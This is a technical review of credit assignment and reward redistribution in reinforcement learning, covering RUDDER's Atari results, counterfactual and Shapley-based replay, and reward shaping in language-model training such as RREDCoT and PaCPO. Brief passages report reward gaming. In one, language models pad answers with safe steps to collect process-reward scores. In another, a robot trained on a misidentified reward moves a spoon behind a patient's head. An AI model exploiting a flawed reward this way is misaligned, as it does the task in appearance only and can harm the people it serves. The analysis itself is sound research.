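*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) deals with luck by changing the baseline instead of the rewards. In its example, Alice plays soccer with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her team wins because her partner Megan is very good. A standard policy-gradient method would reinforce everything Alice did, because nobody knew before the game how good Megan was. A baseline computed in hindsight can include Megan's skill.

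Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Alice's team wins 90% of games with a strong partner and 10% with a weak one, however Alice plays, and both kinds of partner are equally common. Without information about the partner, the expected result is 0, so every win gives Alice's actions a credit of +1. If the baseline includes the partner's skill, the expected result with a strong partner is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a win gives her actions a credit of only +0.2. The average squared credit for Alice's actions, which made no difference, falls from 1 to 0.36.

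Mesnard and colleagues proved that such a baseline keeps the policy update correct on average and never increases the average squared difference between the return and the baseline. Their proof requires the hindsight information to be independent of the agent's action, given the state in which the agent acted. Megan's skill meets this condition because Alice has no influence on it.

The baseline for Alice's passes should not include Megan's performance in the game, because that performance can depend on the passes. Suppose that Megan plays well only after a good pass from Alice, and that the team wins exactly when Megan plays well. A baseline that includes Megan's performance then predicts +1 in every win and −1 in every loss. As with explaining away, Alice's passes always get zero credit, even though the team cannot win without a good one.

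If the hindsight information Φ depends on the action, we can correct the baseline by multiplying it by π(a|x)/P(a|x, Φ), the action's probability under the policy divided by its probability given Φ. Like HCA-return, this correction works only if every action is still possible given Φ. That condition fails here, because Megan's performance shows with certainty whether Alice made a good pass. Even when the correction is valid, it can add so much variance that the hindsight information no longer helps.

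In the watch task, the number of major delays would be suitable hindsight information, because delays occur at the same rate whether or not the agent repaired the watch. For an agent that repairs half of all watches, including this number in the baseline would roughly halve the variance of the policy update. Some noise would remain, because delays cost money only after a repair and the baseline has to average over both choices.

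Someone who knows the environment can choose this kind of information by hand. Otherwise, a model has to extract it from the episode. Mesnard and colleagues show that a generative model can provide information that is independent of the action, but their proof assumes the model is perfect. An imperfect model could let information about the action into the baseline and take credit away from actions that mattered.

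### Replaying an episode with other actions

A more direct approach is to rerun the episode with different actions but the same luck. Li and colleagues do this in a simulator by replacing some of the agent's recorded actions with new choices from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own, and comparing the new return with the original. The difference measures the combined contribution of the replaced actions.

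To divide this contribution among single actions, they use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings fairly. It averages what each member adds over all the orders in which the members could join. Suppose the agent takes the key half the time and, if it has the key, opens the door half the time. Success is worth 100 points. In a successful episode, the contributions are:

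- 50 points for the key alone, because a new choice there would lead to success half the time
- 50 points for the door alone, for the same reason
- 75 points for both, because two new choices would lead to success only a quarter of the time.

The key adds 50 points if it comes first and 25 (75 − 50) if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 37.5. The door also gets 37.5. The two add up to 75, which is the return of 100 minus the 25 points the policy earns on average. An action that makes no difference in any combination gets zero.

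The credits therefore don't add up to the original return. Li and colleagues proved that the credits still give the same average policy update, because the part of the return they omit doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

#### When the luck stays the same

The replay reuses a recorded chance event only if it reaches the same state and takes the same action as in the original episode. Otherwise, the simulator draws a new one. In the maze where the treasure is missing one time in ten, the replay might replace a wait in the corridor with another action. If the agent still opens the door in the same state as in the original episode, the treasure is there in both runs or in neither, so the wait gets zero credit.

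But if the state still records whether the agent waited, the replay never returns to the original state, and the simulator draws the treasure again. Suppose the agent always opens the door and the replay replaces the wait with another action. The wait then gets 100 − 90 = +10 points in a successful episode and 0 − 90 = −90 in an unsuccessful one. These amounts average zero, but each one credits or blames the wait for luck. Detailed states can therefore bring back the noise that the method is meant to remove.

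These rules follow from the assumption that chance events in different states are independent. According to Li and colleagues, any environment can be described this way without changing its best policy. But the description can be wrong about what would have happened in a single episode. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads. Snow falls on half of all days and takes away 20 points on either road. On a snowy day, the driver would also have lost 20 points on the other road, so the choice should not be penalized. If the simulator draws new weather for the other road, the expected loss there is only 10, and the choice gets −10 points. On clear days it gets +10. The driver still learns the right policy on average, but the credit for each choice depends partly on the weather.

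#### Tests against other methods

In Li and colleagues' main test of luck, the agent makes 100 choices. The first leads either to a branch where the last action decides whether the agent earns a point or to one where a coin toss decides. The test compared the Shapley method with others, including RUDDER and COCOA. With no other randomness, several of these did as well as the Shapley method or better. When every reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley method succeeded more often than any of them. It also needed at most a quarter as many episodes, which more than made up for the extra replay after each one.

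In another task, only the first of 100 actions affected the expected return, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The Shapley method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. These tasks are all small environments built to show the effect of noise and delay, and the method has not yet been tested on Atari games or simulated robots.

Li and colleagues also rate each method against a list of requirements. They find that RUDDER doesn't meet the requirement that actions without any effect receive no credit. The −6.65 points for a major delay in the watch task are an example.

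#### The choice of baseline

The credit also depends on the policy that supplies the replacement actions. Li and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where the agent takes a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When the replacements were random actions, almost every step received similar credit, because a random agent could have failed at any of them. When the replacements came from a policy that follows the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost nothing, because that policy would have made the same moves. The credit went to taking the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the policy would not have made.

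Both results are correct, but they use different baselines, and a step that earns no credit under one baseline may still be essential to success. Likewise, an action that the agent's policy always takes earns no credit when that policy is the baseline, even if success depends on it.

The main practical obstacle is that the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and continue with a different action. Replays also take a lot of computation. With 100 actions, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of actions to replace, so the method uses a small random sample. One replay per episode was enough in the coin toss test. In a task with up to 25 actions, all of which had to be correct, the method used 16 replays per episode. It learned in fewer episodes than competing methods there but needed more simulation overall.

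## What went wrong in Atari games

The main evidence on how RUDDER behaves in complex environments comes from 52 Atari games. Redistribution raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 21, sometimes by more than half. Arjona-Medina and colleagues blame spurious rewards for one of the largest drops, in Hero, but they published little evidence for this.

### How the test worked

For each game, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained PPO agents with and without RUDDER for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play at normal speed. They used three random seeds. The final score averages the last ten games of each run, so it covers 30 games but only three separately trained agents.

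The agent's settings were tuned for the baseline, which has no reward redistribution, and then reused with RUDDER. Some of RUDDER's lower scores may therefore come from settings that didn't suit it.

The return predictor trained on chunks of 512 steps instead of whole games. It also restarted whenever the agent lost a life, so it could not redistribute reward from one life to an earlier one.

Many Atari games award points soon after the action that earns them, and the baseline received those points immediately. RUDDER's predictor had to learn from the total score which steps had earned the points. In such games, redistribution can do little to reduce delay and can move reward away from the step that earned it.

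### Gains and losses

Arjona-Medina and colleagues report higher final scores with RUDDER in 29 games and with the baseline in 23. But two of the 23 are ties in their table, with both agents scoring 21 in Pong and zero in Montezuma's Revenge. If each of the other 50 games were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 21 would occur about a third of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that redistribution helps.

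The changes were often large, however. Among games with positive scores, the final score more than doubled in seven and fell by more than half in four. In Bowling, it rose from 56.3 with the baseline to 192 with RUDDER. The baseline learned almost nothing, since its final score was below its average of 61.5 over training. RUDDER's average was 179, so it must have learned the game early.

Bowling is one of four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected because high scores depend on learning from delayed rewards. The final score also rose in the other three, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. But RUDDER made no difference in Skiing, another game with a long delay.

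### Five diagnoses in one sentence

In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, reviewers criticized the analysis of these results. One noted that RUDDER did worse in many games even though redistribution should leave the best policies unchanged, and asked for visualizations of where it fails. Another found the Atari results hard to judge for the same reason.

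The final version of the paper attributes most failures to the LSTM and lists five examples. The table shows all of them except Montezuma's Revenge, along with three large drops that the paper doesn't explain.

| Game | Final score, baseline | Final score, RUDDER | Change in average score over training | Change in final score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | −46.5% | −53.5% | Spurious rewards |
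| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | −3.9 points | −4.8 points | Explaining away |
| Q*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 | −33.8% | −42.2% | Overfitting to the first levels |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | −29.5% | −18.1% | Slow learning |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 | −49.7% | −77.3% | None |
| Asteroids | 310,505 | 154,479 | −77.8% | −50.2% | None |
| Private Eye | 100 | 33.3 | −66.4% | −66.7% | None |

These scores allow a rough check of the diagnoses. An agent that only learns slowly should fall behind early and then catch up. This fits Breakout, where the gap was smaller at the end of training than on average over training. In Hero, Double Dunk and Q*bert, the gap was larger at the end, so slow learning alone is a less likely explanation.

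#### Hero

The scores in Hero are consistent with spurious rewards that kept misleading the agent, but they don't show that this happened. The paper plots redistributed rewards only for Bowling and Venture, and the video in the *Blog post to RUDDER* shows only Bowling, so neither source shows which steps in Hero received undeserved reward. The paper also doesn't report how large these rewards were or whether the score recovered without them.

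Other parts of the method could also have lowered the score. RUDDER adds a second value estimate to the policy network, and training this estimate changes layers that the policy also uses. The rewards also change as the predictor learns, so the agent's value estimates have to keep adjusting.

#### Double Dunk

Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute the problem in Double Dunk, a basketball game, to explaining away, where the predictor infers the outcome from a later state instead of from the action that caused it. The way they trained the LSTM makes this plausible. To save time, they propagated each prediction error back through at most 128 steps, so an error at the end of a 512-step chunk can't teach the network to store information from the first 384 steps. Only the loss terms for earlier predictions can do that, and they have lower weights. If a late frame also reveals the outcome, the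 network can more easily learn to use that frame.

#### Q*bert and Montezuma's Revenge

Overfitting means that a model fits its training data well but does poorly on new data. Every game of Q*bert starts at the first level, so the predictor probably saw far more of the early levels than the later ones. Its predictions, and therefore the rewards, may have become erratic on unfamiliar levels. A better agent reaches later levels more often, which could explain why the gap was larger at the end of training.

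The diagnosis for Montezuma's Revenge is an exploration problem. The agent almost never found a reward there, so RUDDER had almost nothing to redistribute.

#### Drops without a diagnosis

Final scores fell by more than 10% in sixteen games, and the paper explains only four of these drops. Among games with positive scores, Gopher had the largest percentage drop, which the paper does not explain. The drop in Private Eye may be due to chance, because an average of 33.3 is what three runs would give if one scored 100 and two scored zero.

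### Reward plots for Bowling and Venture

In Bowling, the player chooses where to release the ball and can curve it as it rolls. The game awards points only at the end of a turn, which lasts more than 200 frames. In the published plot, redistributed reward appears much earlier, when the agent steers the ball towards the pins, and again when the ball hits them. In the blog post's video, the agent also receives negative reward for leaving pins standing.

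In Venture, the player earns points only for picking up treasure. RUDDER gives the agent reward for entering a room that contains treasure, and increases the reward as the agent approaches the treasure. In both games, RUDDER places reward at steps that a human player would recognize as progress.

This is better than the paper's evidence for Hero, but it comes from a few examples in two games where RUDDER did well. In the Bowling plot, some of the reward comes when the ball has already hit the pins. The agent can no longer affect the roll by then, so that reward goes to whatever action it happens to take. This does little harm if every possible action would receive the same amount.

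A plot also can't show why the prediction rose. According to the *Blog post to RUDDER*, the LSTM finds the events that "correlate with the reward the most", so it may respond to the path of the ball or to something that usually accompanies a good roll. Telling these apart would require changing one in the game without changing the other.

The paper also says, in a single sentence on successes, that RUDDER rewarded the agent for moving towards the finished igloo in Frostbite, surfacing for oxygen in Seaquest and shooting at the enemy boss's shield in Phoenix. Final scores rose in all three games, from 46,758 to 190,123 in Phoenix. But the paper has no reward plots for these games, so its explanations for the gains are as hard to check as the one for the drop in Hero.

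### The quality score

The Atari version has a safeguard against a poor predictor. It rescales all rewards so that the largest return so far, positive or negative, has a size of 10. It then calculates

quality = 1 − |G − g(T)| / 2,

where G is the actual return, g(T) is the last prediction and any negative result counts as zero. A perfect last prediction gives a quality of 1, an error of 1 gives 0.5, and an error of 2 or more gives 0.

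The agent calculates each action's advantage twice, once from the original rewards and once from the redistributed ones, and combines the two:

advantage = (1 − quality) × original advantage + quality × redistributed advantage.

For example, suppose an action has an advantage of +0.2 under the original rewards and −0.6 under the redistributed ones. At a quality of 0.5, the combined advantage is −0.2, so the policy becomes less likely to choose the action. At a quality of 0, the combined advantage is +0.2, so the policy becomes more likely to choose it.

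#### What the score misses

The score depends only on the last prediction, so it can't detect reward assigned to the wrong steps. The table compares three predictors in a version of the maze where the treasure is always there and the return is 10.

| Predictor | Walking to the key | Taking the key | Waiting | Opening the door | Last prediction | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
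| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Predictor B assigns the key's reward to the wait in the corridor, but its quality is perfect, like A's, so the agent learns entirely from B's misplaced rewards. Predictor C predicts the rewards for the key and the wait correctly and only underestimates the door, but its quality is 0, so its rewards have no effect on the policy.

The quality score also counts chance as prediction error. If the treasure is missing one time in ten, the correct last prediction is 9. The quality is then 0.5 when the treasure is there and 0 when it isn't, even though no predictor could do better.

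Rescaling can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the largest return so far is 5,000 points, but most episodes return between 0 and 500, which becomes 0 to 1 on the new scale. A network that always predicts 0.5 has a quality of at least 0.75 in those episodes without having learned anything about which steps matter.

When a chunk ends before the game does, G includes the agent's forecast of future reward, so the predictor can have high quality by matching a wrong forecast.

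Each round of predictor training ends once this same quality score is above 0 for every sample in the last five passes of eight samples each. A round can therefore end with errors of almost a fifth of the largest return, and the stopping rule does not depend on how the reward is spread over the earlier steps.

### Other Atari tests

Recent work on reward redistribution has often used environments other than Atari games. Selvakumar compared his method with RUDDER on a watch-repair task, and Corcoll and colleagues ran their tests in the game Crafter. Two other studies used Atari games but tested related methods instead of RUDDER.

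*InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues, 2021) tested InferNet, a form of least-squares return decomposition, on 40 Atari games with all reward withheld until the end of each episode. Agents trained on the inferred rewards beat agents trained on the delayed reward in 32 games, but matched or beat agents trained on the original immediate rewards in only eight.

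These results are not directly comparable with RUDDER's 29 out of 52, because RUDDER's baseline received points as soon as the game awarded them. The closer comparison is between InferNet and immediate rewards, and InferNet usually did worse. Misplaced reward and the time the network needs to learn may each explain part of this gap. When Sanz Ausin and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, InferNet matched or beat immediate rewards in 23 games, mainly because the noise hurt the agents that used those rewards directly.

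The second study, *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum* (2019), replaced the usual discounting with a learned function for combining an episode's rewards. On 12 Atari games, the learned function brought large gains where rewards were delayed and mixed results where they were frequent.

RUDDER's results look less clearly related to delay when games are grouped as in this study, apparently by how long an agent takes to get its first reward. This grouping puts Seaquest, one of RUDDER's four delayed-reward games, among the games with frequent rewards. RUDDER's results include 11 of the 12 games. RUDDER raised the final score in two of the three games with the longest delays, two of the three with intermediate delays and four of the five with frequent rewards. Eleven games are too few to settle the question, and the time to the first reward is only a rough measure of delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues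 instead count the frames between a reward and the first action related to it.

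## Redistributed reward in language-model training

A language model solving a mathematics problem may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before a program checks the final answer and returns a single score. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Agents that browse the web or edit code may make a hundred tool calls before they get a score.

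The most popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't assign credit to individual steps. The model writes several answers to the same question, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is the answer's score minus the group's average. If one answer in four is correct, every token in it gets +0.75, including any detours, and every token in the other three gets −0.25, including any sound reasoning.

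Finer methods divide the advantage among tokens, longer segments of reasoning or the turns of a conversation. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies the advantage by nonnegative token weights that add up to 1. These weights can't change the advantage's sign, so a sound step in a wrong answer may be penalized less but never rewarded. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to an agent's turns without training an extra model to judge progress.

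The phrase "spurious rewards" has another meaning in this field. Shao, Li and colleagues used it in the title of a 2025 paper on training language models with random or wrong labels, where the score for the whole answer is unreliable. A redistributed reward can be spurious even when the final score is right, because the method may divide that score wrongly among the steps.

### How RREDCoT scores a segment

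*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In RUDDER, the ideal reward is the difference between consecutive action values. This is simpler for text because the next state is always the text so far plus the new segment. The ideal reward for a segment is therefore the expected score with the segment minus the expected score without it. If the model would answer correctly 40% of the time without the segment and 70% of the time with it, the segment should earn 0.3.

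Measuring these percentages would require many fresh completions from every segment. RREDCoT instead splits the expected score into a part from answering now and a part from reasoning further. It estimates the first part as the probability that the model gives to a known reference answer y\*. For the second, it uses the probability of a reference solution u\*, a worked solution that usually comes with the problem. Before normalization, a segment's reward is

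[p(y\* | with segment) − p(y\* | without)] + [p(u\* | with segment) − p(u\* | without)].

The language model itself replaces RUDDER's LSTM, and the calculation doesn't require it to generate new text. The calculation took about 0.3 GPU-hours for one answer to each problem in MATH-500, a standard test set, while sampling 20 completions from each segment took about 80 GPU-hours.

The method chooses the segments by first splitting the text at markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighbouring pieces where the model was least uncertain about what to write, until a set number, such as 40, remains.

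### When a likelier answer is not better reasoning

A segment can earn reward just by mentioning the answer early. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model writes "I suspect it's 12" before doing the calculation that confirms it. The probability of answering 12 immediately might rise from 0.1 to 0.8 after the guess and to 0.9 after the calculation. The first bracket then gives 0.7 to the guess and 0.1 to the calculation. But if the model would have done the same calculation without guessing, the guess didn't change its chance of success and should get no reward. The second bracket would cancel the error only if the guess also made the reference solution less likely by 0.7, which there is no reason to expect.

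Ielanskyi and colleagues don't test for this. They could do so by inserting the bare answer into an otherwise useless segment and checking whether the segment earns reward. The closest they come is a comparison with a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. On 100 examples, RREDCoT's rewards tracked the ground truth better than that model's scores. But the ground truth appears to be whether the final answer was correct, so the comparison can't show whether the rewarded steps were sound.

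A good segment can also lose reward, because the second bracket counts only the reference solution. If that solution factorizes a quadratic equation, a segment that begins to complete the square may make the reference solution less likely, even though both methods give the same answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that leaving out other correct solutions makes the estimated value too low. They concede that the estimated differences "could even be nonsensical" when a problem has several very different solutions, but they assume such problems are rare.

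The reference answer may be wrong. In the dataset for their smaller experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues found problems that were labelled hard but looked easy. Almost all of those without a worked solution had incorrect answers, so they kept only problems with a worked solution.

### From segment scores to training weights

RREDCoT turns the segment scores into weights and multiplies the answer's advantage by them. Return equivalence requires the weights to add up to 1, and the paper uses two ways of normalizing them.

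The main experiment divides each score by the sum of the absolute values. Scores of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 have absolute values that add up to 1, so the division leaves them unchanged, but the scores themselves add up to 0.6. An answer with these scores loses 40% of its total reward, while an answer with no negative scores loses none.

The smaller experiment uses a softmax, which makes every weight positive and the total exactly 1, so even segments that have no effect get some of the reward. Suppose there are 120 segments, the maximum in that experiment, and one makes the answer 7.4 times as likely while the other 119 have no effect. If the scores are changes in log-probability, the useful segment gets 7.4/(7.4 + 119), or about 6%, of the reward, and the others share the remaining 94%.

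Ielanskyi and colleagues cite RUDDER's Theorem 1 as their guarantee. But their training formula gives each token only the weight of its own segment, and the switch-and-key example showed that the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that learns only from immediate rewards.

The formula can also reverse the signal if it uses GRPO's advantages together with a reference answer. An answer that scores below its group's average has a negative advantage. If one of its segments made the correct answer more likely, that segment has a positive weight. The product of the weight and the advantage is then negative, so training discourages the segment. The smaller experiment avoids this by measuring how much each segment contributed to the model's own answer. In a wrong answer, most of the penalty then goes to the segments that led to the mistake.

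### Results on mathematics problems

In the main experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps, allowing answers of up to 25,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with eight attempts per question.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
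| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better on four of the five tests, but the margins are small. With 30 questions in each AIME set, its largest lead is less than two questions. The paper gives one result per method and no measure of variation between training runs. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and each method had its own learning rate. No control run shuffled the weights among the segments, so the scores can't show that the gain came from rewarding the right segments.

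In the smaller experiment, the researchers used RREDCoT to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. The trained model beat published versions of the same model trained with GRPO on three of five tests. This comparison used the best of two checkpoints for RREDCoT and the best of three for GRPO.

*Rollouts*, which are fresh completions from a chosen point in the text, give more direct evidence that the rewarded segments matter. Ielanskyi and colleagues sampled 20 rollouts at each segment boundary and used the estimated gain in expected score as a stand-in for a segment's true value. RREDCoT's rewards matched these gains better than two attribution methods that don't use the correct answer. The match was closest late in the reasoning. By then the model may already have written down its result, so a good match there doesn't rule out reward for merely mentioning the answer.

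The rollouts are also too noisy to rank most segments. With about five rollouts, the estimated value has a standard deviation of just under 0.1. With 20 rollouts, this would fall to about 0.05, and the difference between two such estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 1 over 40 segments, the average segment adds only 0.0125. The comparison can therefore confirm only large jumps.

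### Turn-level rewards in social dialogue

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress with a rule-based check instead of a probability. In one scenario, Leo has to find out whether his colleague Maya can attend a client meeting. If she can, she should present and he should review her slide. Otherwise, he should present. A program checks whether the final plan works, which is worth 0.8 of the score, and a language model judges whether the conversation supports the plan, which is worth the other 0.2.

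Their method, PaCPO, asks the agent after each turn which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact and have no correct plan in common. The agent's progress score, or potential, is 0.25 if its tentative plan works in its own version. Once the private fact is known, the potential rises by another 0.10 if the agent's plan from the other version would fail in this one. Each turn earns the change in potential, and the potential returns to zero at the end:

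| Turn | Situation | Potential | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leo wrongly assumes that Maya will present | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Leo knows that Maya can't attend and plans to present | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| 3 | They settle the details | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | Both record the correct plan; the score is 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 |

The last reward works like RUDDER's compensation reward. It keeps every total exact, unlike the weights in RREDCoT's main experiment. A lucky guess can still earn reward early. In the version where Maya can attend, Leo's assumption in turn 1 would be right by accident and earn 0.25.

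A fixed total also prevents a language model from gaining reward by writing safe steps that contribute nothing. The model can do this when a process reward model scores each step and training maximizes the sum of the scores. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a method called PURE that counters this by valuing a solution according to its worst remaining step.

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations per method and tested it on 240 tasks. The share of tasks that passed both checks rose from 20.4% before training to 25.0% with PPO, 26.3% with GRPO and 28.3% with PaCPO. They also ran the control that RREDCoT lacks, shuffling the credit among the turns. PaCPO still reached 26.3%, so it kept about three quarters of its gain even when the credit went to the wrong turns.

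Correct and shuffled credit differ by only five tasks. For two independent samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, twice the gap. PaCPO also produced no more workable plans than GRPO. Its lead came from conversations that supported the plan better, and the potential doesn't measure that support.

### A model's guess and a re-executed alternative

Neither RREDCoT nor PaCPO replaces a step and runs the rest of the task again. *From Reasoning to Agentic* distinguishes this kind of re-execution from a model's estimate of what would have happened. In re-execution, the researcher restores the situation before the step, tries both the original action and an alternative, and lets the task continue under the same conditions. The average difference in return is then an unbiased estimate of the original action's effect relative to the alternative. A model's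 probability or a judge's rating may still be useful for training, but the survey treats it as a proxy until someone checks it against real continuations.

Transcripts alone may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server is in one of two hidden states, each half the time. The agent happens to use tool A whenever the server is in the first state and tool B whenever it is in the second, and every task succeeds. The transcripts would be the same whether tool A works in both states and tool B only in the second, which would make A's success rate 50 percentage points higher overall, or B works in both and A only in the first, which would make B's higher by the same amount.

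### Step credit compared with fresh rollouts

PPO normally trains a value network to predict the final score from the text so far, much as a return predictor does. *VinePPO* (2024) compared such a network's predictions with the average score of 256 rollouts from each reasoning step. The network often rated bad states as good and good states as bad, and its accuracy rose only gradually to 65%. It was less accurate on later steps, possibly because they resembled its training data less. VinePPO's own estimates were 70–90% accurate, but the comparison probably favors them because both they and the reference come from rollouts.

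Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested two ways of scoring an agent's steps in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Zhang resumed recorded games at selected turns, played either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, finish. The reference credit for the original action is its success rate minus the average for the four alternatives.

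One score was adapted from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* and measures how likely the action looks once the outcome is known. The other came from a judge, a larger language model that rated each step −1, 0 or 1. Zhang compared both with the reference using rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. With three rollouts per action, the median correlation within a game was 0.02 for the hindsight score and 0.11 for the judge, and only the judge's result was statistically significant.

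The reference is noisy too, so these low values don't prove that the scores are useless. If every action succeeds half the time, three rollouts per action leave a standard error of about 0.32 in the reference credit. To check whether the reference was reproducible, Zhang computed it twice at 172 turns, using independent sets of 16 rollouts per action, or 27,520 rollouts in total. The ordinary correlation between the two sets was 0.74, but the rank correlation was only 0.33. Probably a few large effects appeared in both sets, while the order of the many small ones was mostly noise. The effect was clearly different from zero in only three of the 172 turns.

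The order was more stable within individual games. The median rank correlation was 0.60 across the 29 of 43 games where Zhang could calculate it. Measured against 16 rollouts per action, the judge's median correlation rose to 0.78, but this covers only 13 games and the confidence interval extends down to zero.

Zhang also tested whether the scores could locate the mistake in 30 failed games. He used the hindsight score to choose one of four turns, then used rollouts to choose the best alternative action there. This action succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original one, but only 3.3 points more often than an action chosen the same way at a random turn (confidence interval −2.1 to 13.3). The gain may come largely from trying other actions rather than from finding the right turn. The study covers one agent in one game, and neither score comes from a trained return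 predictor like RUDDER's.

Rollouts from a text also depend on how the researcher restarts the model. Most studies restart it by feeding the earlier text back in. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) found that this doesn't exactly restore the model's internal state, because rounding errors depend on how the software groups its calculations. Matteson replaced single uncertain tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems and estimated each token's credit from the change in correct answers.

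In the main test, with four rollouts per version, the estimated credit changed between positive, zero and negative for 34% of tokens when Matteson fed the text back in instead of resuming from the saved state, and for 15% when Matteson repeated the saved-state run. Most of these changes were to or from zero, and the errors roughly cancelled, so averages over many tokens are fairly reliable. But a method that trains only on tokens with high estimated credit would select a different set. Software that keeps the order of the calculations fixed removed the disagreement completely.

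## Checks to run before the agent learns from the new rewards

A researcher can find some faults by calculating a few averages from the recorded episodes. Others show up only when the researcher changes an action or part of a state and observes what follows. The table lists the checks roughly in order of effort and shows which faults each one can detect.

| Check | Prediction error | Luck | Later habits | Missing reward | Status |
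|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals match the return | Only in the last prediction | No | No | No | Published |
| Error on held-out episodes | Yes | No | No | Rarely | Standard practice; the breakdown by step and policy is a proposal |
| Reward still to come is zero | Yes | No | No | Yes | Published theory, proposed as a check |
| Irrelevant steps earn nothing | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | Proposal |
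| Rewards agree across seeds | Partly | No | No | Partly | Proposal |
| Predictor fails on shuffled returns | Only memorization | No | No | No | Proposal |
| Forced actions | Yes | Yes | Depends on the continuation policy | Yes | Published for other credit methods |
| Changed features | Yes | No | No | Yes | Published for agents, proposed for predictors |
| Short trial run | Shows harm but not its cause | Same | Same | Same | Published for learned rewards |

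### Checks on recorded episodes

#### Totals

The first check is to add up an episode's redistributed rewards, including any compensation reward, and subtract the actual return. The result should be zero apart from rounding errors. This is RUDDER's condition for strict return equivalence, and Corcoll and colleagues' method meets it by design. When their program stops tracing a reward back to earlier events, for example when the remaining share is very small, it leaves that share at the last event it reached. Selvakumar's version of RUDDER meets the condition only approximately, because its rewards add up to the network's last prediction and its formula has no compensation reward.

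If the totals don't match, the next step is to average the gaps separately for each way an episode can end. Gaps that average zero for every ending only add noise. A positive average gap for one ending makes that ending look better than it is.

If the learning method discounts later rewards, the discounted totals need checking too. Corcoll and colleagues allow discounting after redistribution, so their guarantee covers only the undiscounted total.

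#### Error on held-out episodes

The second check measures the prediction error at each time step, using episodes the predictor has not trained on. This error is hard to interpret, because even a perfect predictor can't foresee chance events. In the maze, where the return is either 100 or 0, a correct prediction of 60 has a root-mean-square error of 49 points.

The change in the error from one step to the next is more useful. If every prediction is the true expected return given the episode so far, then

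drop in mean squared error at step t = mean squared redistributed reward at step t.

Suppose a third of all agents take the key at step 2, which raises their expected return from 20 to 60, and the others are certain to fail, which lowers theirs to 0. The predictor's mean squared error falls by 800, from 1,600 to 800. The rewards are +40 in a third of the episodes and −20 in the rest, so their mean square is also 800, which matches the drop in error. Now suppose the predictor wrongly raises its estimate from 60 to 75 while agents with the key wait in the corridor. The mean square of this reward is 225, but the mean squared error for these agents rises from 2,400 to 2,625, so the returns don't support the reward.

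This comparison doesn't detect a predictor that ignores the key until the door opens. The predictor assigns the key zero reward and its error doesn't change at that step, so the two sides of the comparison are equal.

The calculation also needs separate sets of episodes from the recorded policy, the agent's latest policy and a more exploratory one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that a test on familiar episodes can mislead. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained networks to infer a reward function from 52,326 pairs of episodes, with the better episode in each pair labelled. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

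| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Learned reward: policy trained on learned / true reward | Success rate: policy trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. The policies had therefore maximized the learned reward, and the reward itself was wrong. In most recorded episodes of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward favoured a smaller signed distance, which encouraged the robot to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

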